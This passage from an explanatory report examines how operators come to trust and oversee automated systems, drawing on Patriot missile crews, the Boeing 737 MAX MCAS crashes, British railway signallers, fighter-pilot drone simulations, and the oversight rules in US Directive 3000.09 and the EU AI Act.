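Hawley has become less confident in training. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely, which is close to the argument for situation-specific training. But he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because humans are so bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens. He isn't a neutral witness, since he warned the Army about these dangers in 1992 and much of his later writing is about how it received his recommendations. But the Pentagon's testers also repeatedly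 criticised the training.

He also warns against trusting automation too little. Operators who insisted on closely controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Patriot crews knew about automatic mode but not about its weaknesses. Airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737 MAX had not been told about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

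After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted movements of the stabiliser. The second crash came four months later. Written instructions had not been enough, and pilots might have done better if they had practised the emergency in a simulator.

The agency's airworthiness directive of November 2020, which set the conditions for the aircraft's return to service, went much further. It required new software that compares the readings of two sensors, keeps MCAS off if they disagree, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Airlines also had to install a working alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree and revise the procedures in the flight manual. Separately, the agency required pilots to complete new training, including simulator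 sessions, before they flew the aircraft again.

The regulator therefore combined better performance, more transparency and more training. The aircraft's later safety record can't show how much each contributed. After the redesign, one bad sensor should no longer set off MCAS, so pilots have one fewer failure to catch, while the alert and the training help if something else goes wrong. None of this measures whether pilots trust the aircraft again, and restoring their trust before fixing the software would have been dangerous.

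### Experienced operators in everyday use

We learn little from accidents about how professionals use automation on an ordinary day. For *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a researcher observed 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This software sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train should go first when some are late. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually leave it on and override particular decisions.

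The researcher recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and then gave him a questionnaire. On average, signallers spent 9 percent of the time intervening, but the figure ranged from 1 to 19 percent. Balfe and colleagues compared people who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, and found that those who intervened least reported significantly more trust in the software. (In the simulator test of Army aviators, by contrast, trust scores did not predict how much people used the automation.)

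Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its competence. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, which would seriously challenge the view that performance comes first.

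But the evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The study mainly compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. All the signallers agreed that the software performed well in normal conditions, so that opinion could not explain why some intervened more than others. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, there were 57 possible comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance. Nine were, but the answers probably overlapped too much to count as nine separate findings.

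One of the nine differences was that signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that the software gives explicit information about what it will do, even though it does not indicate which route it will set. Some of them may have had a good opinion of the software and rated it highly on everything, including how well they understood it.

The study also can't show that understanding causes people to intervene less, or that intervening less is better. Some signallers may have stepped in early to prevent delays, and the study did not measure how well the trains ran. Stable differences in understanding also can't explain why one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, which was reportedly running smoothly both times.

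The signallers' answers support the case for situation-specific knowledge more than the idea that people abandon imperfect machines. They rated the software poor at handling disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet only one signaller chose not to use it during the 24 observation sessions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn when they can trust the software and take over otherwise. If so, they learned this mainly through years of experience rather than from a display.

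The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system leaves pilots less time to judge its decisions. It takes control of a fighter when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Balfe and colleagues summarise a study of a prototype collision avoidance system, which found that false alarms, the system's performance and transparency, and familiarity with the manoeuvre all affected test pilots' trust.

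Pilots have good reason to care about false alarms, because an unnecessary pull-up takes control of the aircraft from them. Familiarity also matters, because a pilot who knows what the manoeuvre feels like is less likely to mistake it for a malfunction. Good performance and experience with the system can therefore both build trust, but the study did not examine how trust affected pilots' use of the system.

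### Fighter pilots and a faulty drone

In a simulation by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, a faulty drone did not significantly lower fighter pilots' trust in reliable ones. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, which put 13 experienced pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four drones for errors and chose one to attack a ground target. One drone was faulty in four scenarios, and all four drones worked properly in the other two.

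Lyons and colleagues also tested whether giving some drones different names and apparent capabilities would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

Distrust had spread in the earlier experiment with four drones, and the pilots' expertise may explain why it did not spread here. But there were no novices doing the same task to compare them with. The pilots also had to watch each drone for errors, and this may have helped them tell which one was at fault. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small spread of distrust, and Lyons wants other researchers to repeat it. It also took place in a simulator, so it shows how professionals judge machines but not what they would do with real drones in combat.

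Even if distrust doesn't spread to other machines, a faulty one still makes more work for its operators. Pilots reported a heavier workload when dealing with the unreliable drone. Teaching them to distrust only that drone would keep them using the others, but they would still have to watch the faulty one.

### What the rules require

Rules for military and civilian AI now call for both operator training and system transparency. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on system status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

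The history of the Patriot missile system is a reason to doubt that requiring human control is enough. Hawley writes that air and missile defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect, and officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

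The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" civilian uses, such as software for selecting job applicants, but not military systems. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and must provide instructions that describe their accuracy and limitations. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the danger of over-reliance, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

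Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 under the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Neither the directive nor the Act specifies how many of a system's errors a trained operator must catch. A developer could therefore provide a clear display and a training course without showing that they improve operators' decisions.

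ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper on military AI, proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. Certification would identify where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. Testers had discovered some of this information about Patriot before 2003, so certification would protect crews only if the findings also reached their trainers.
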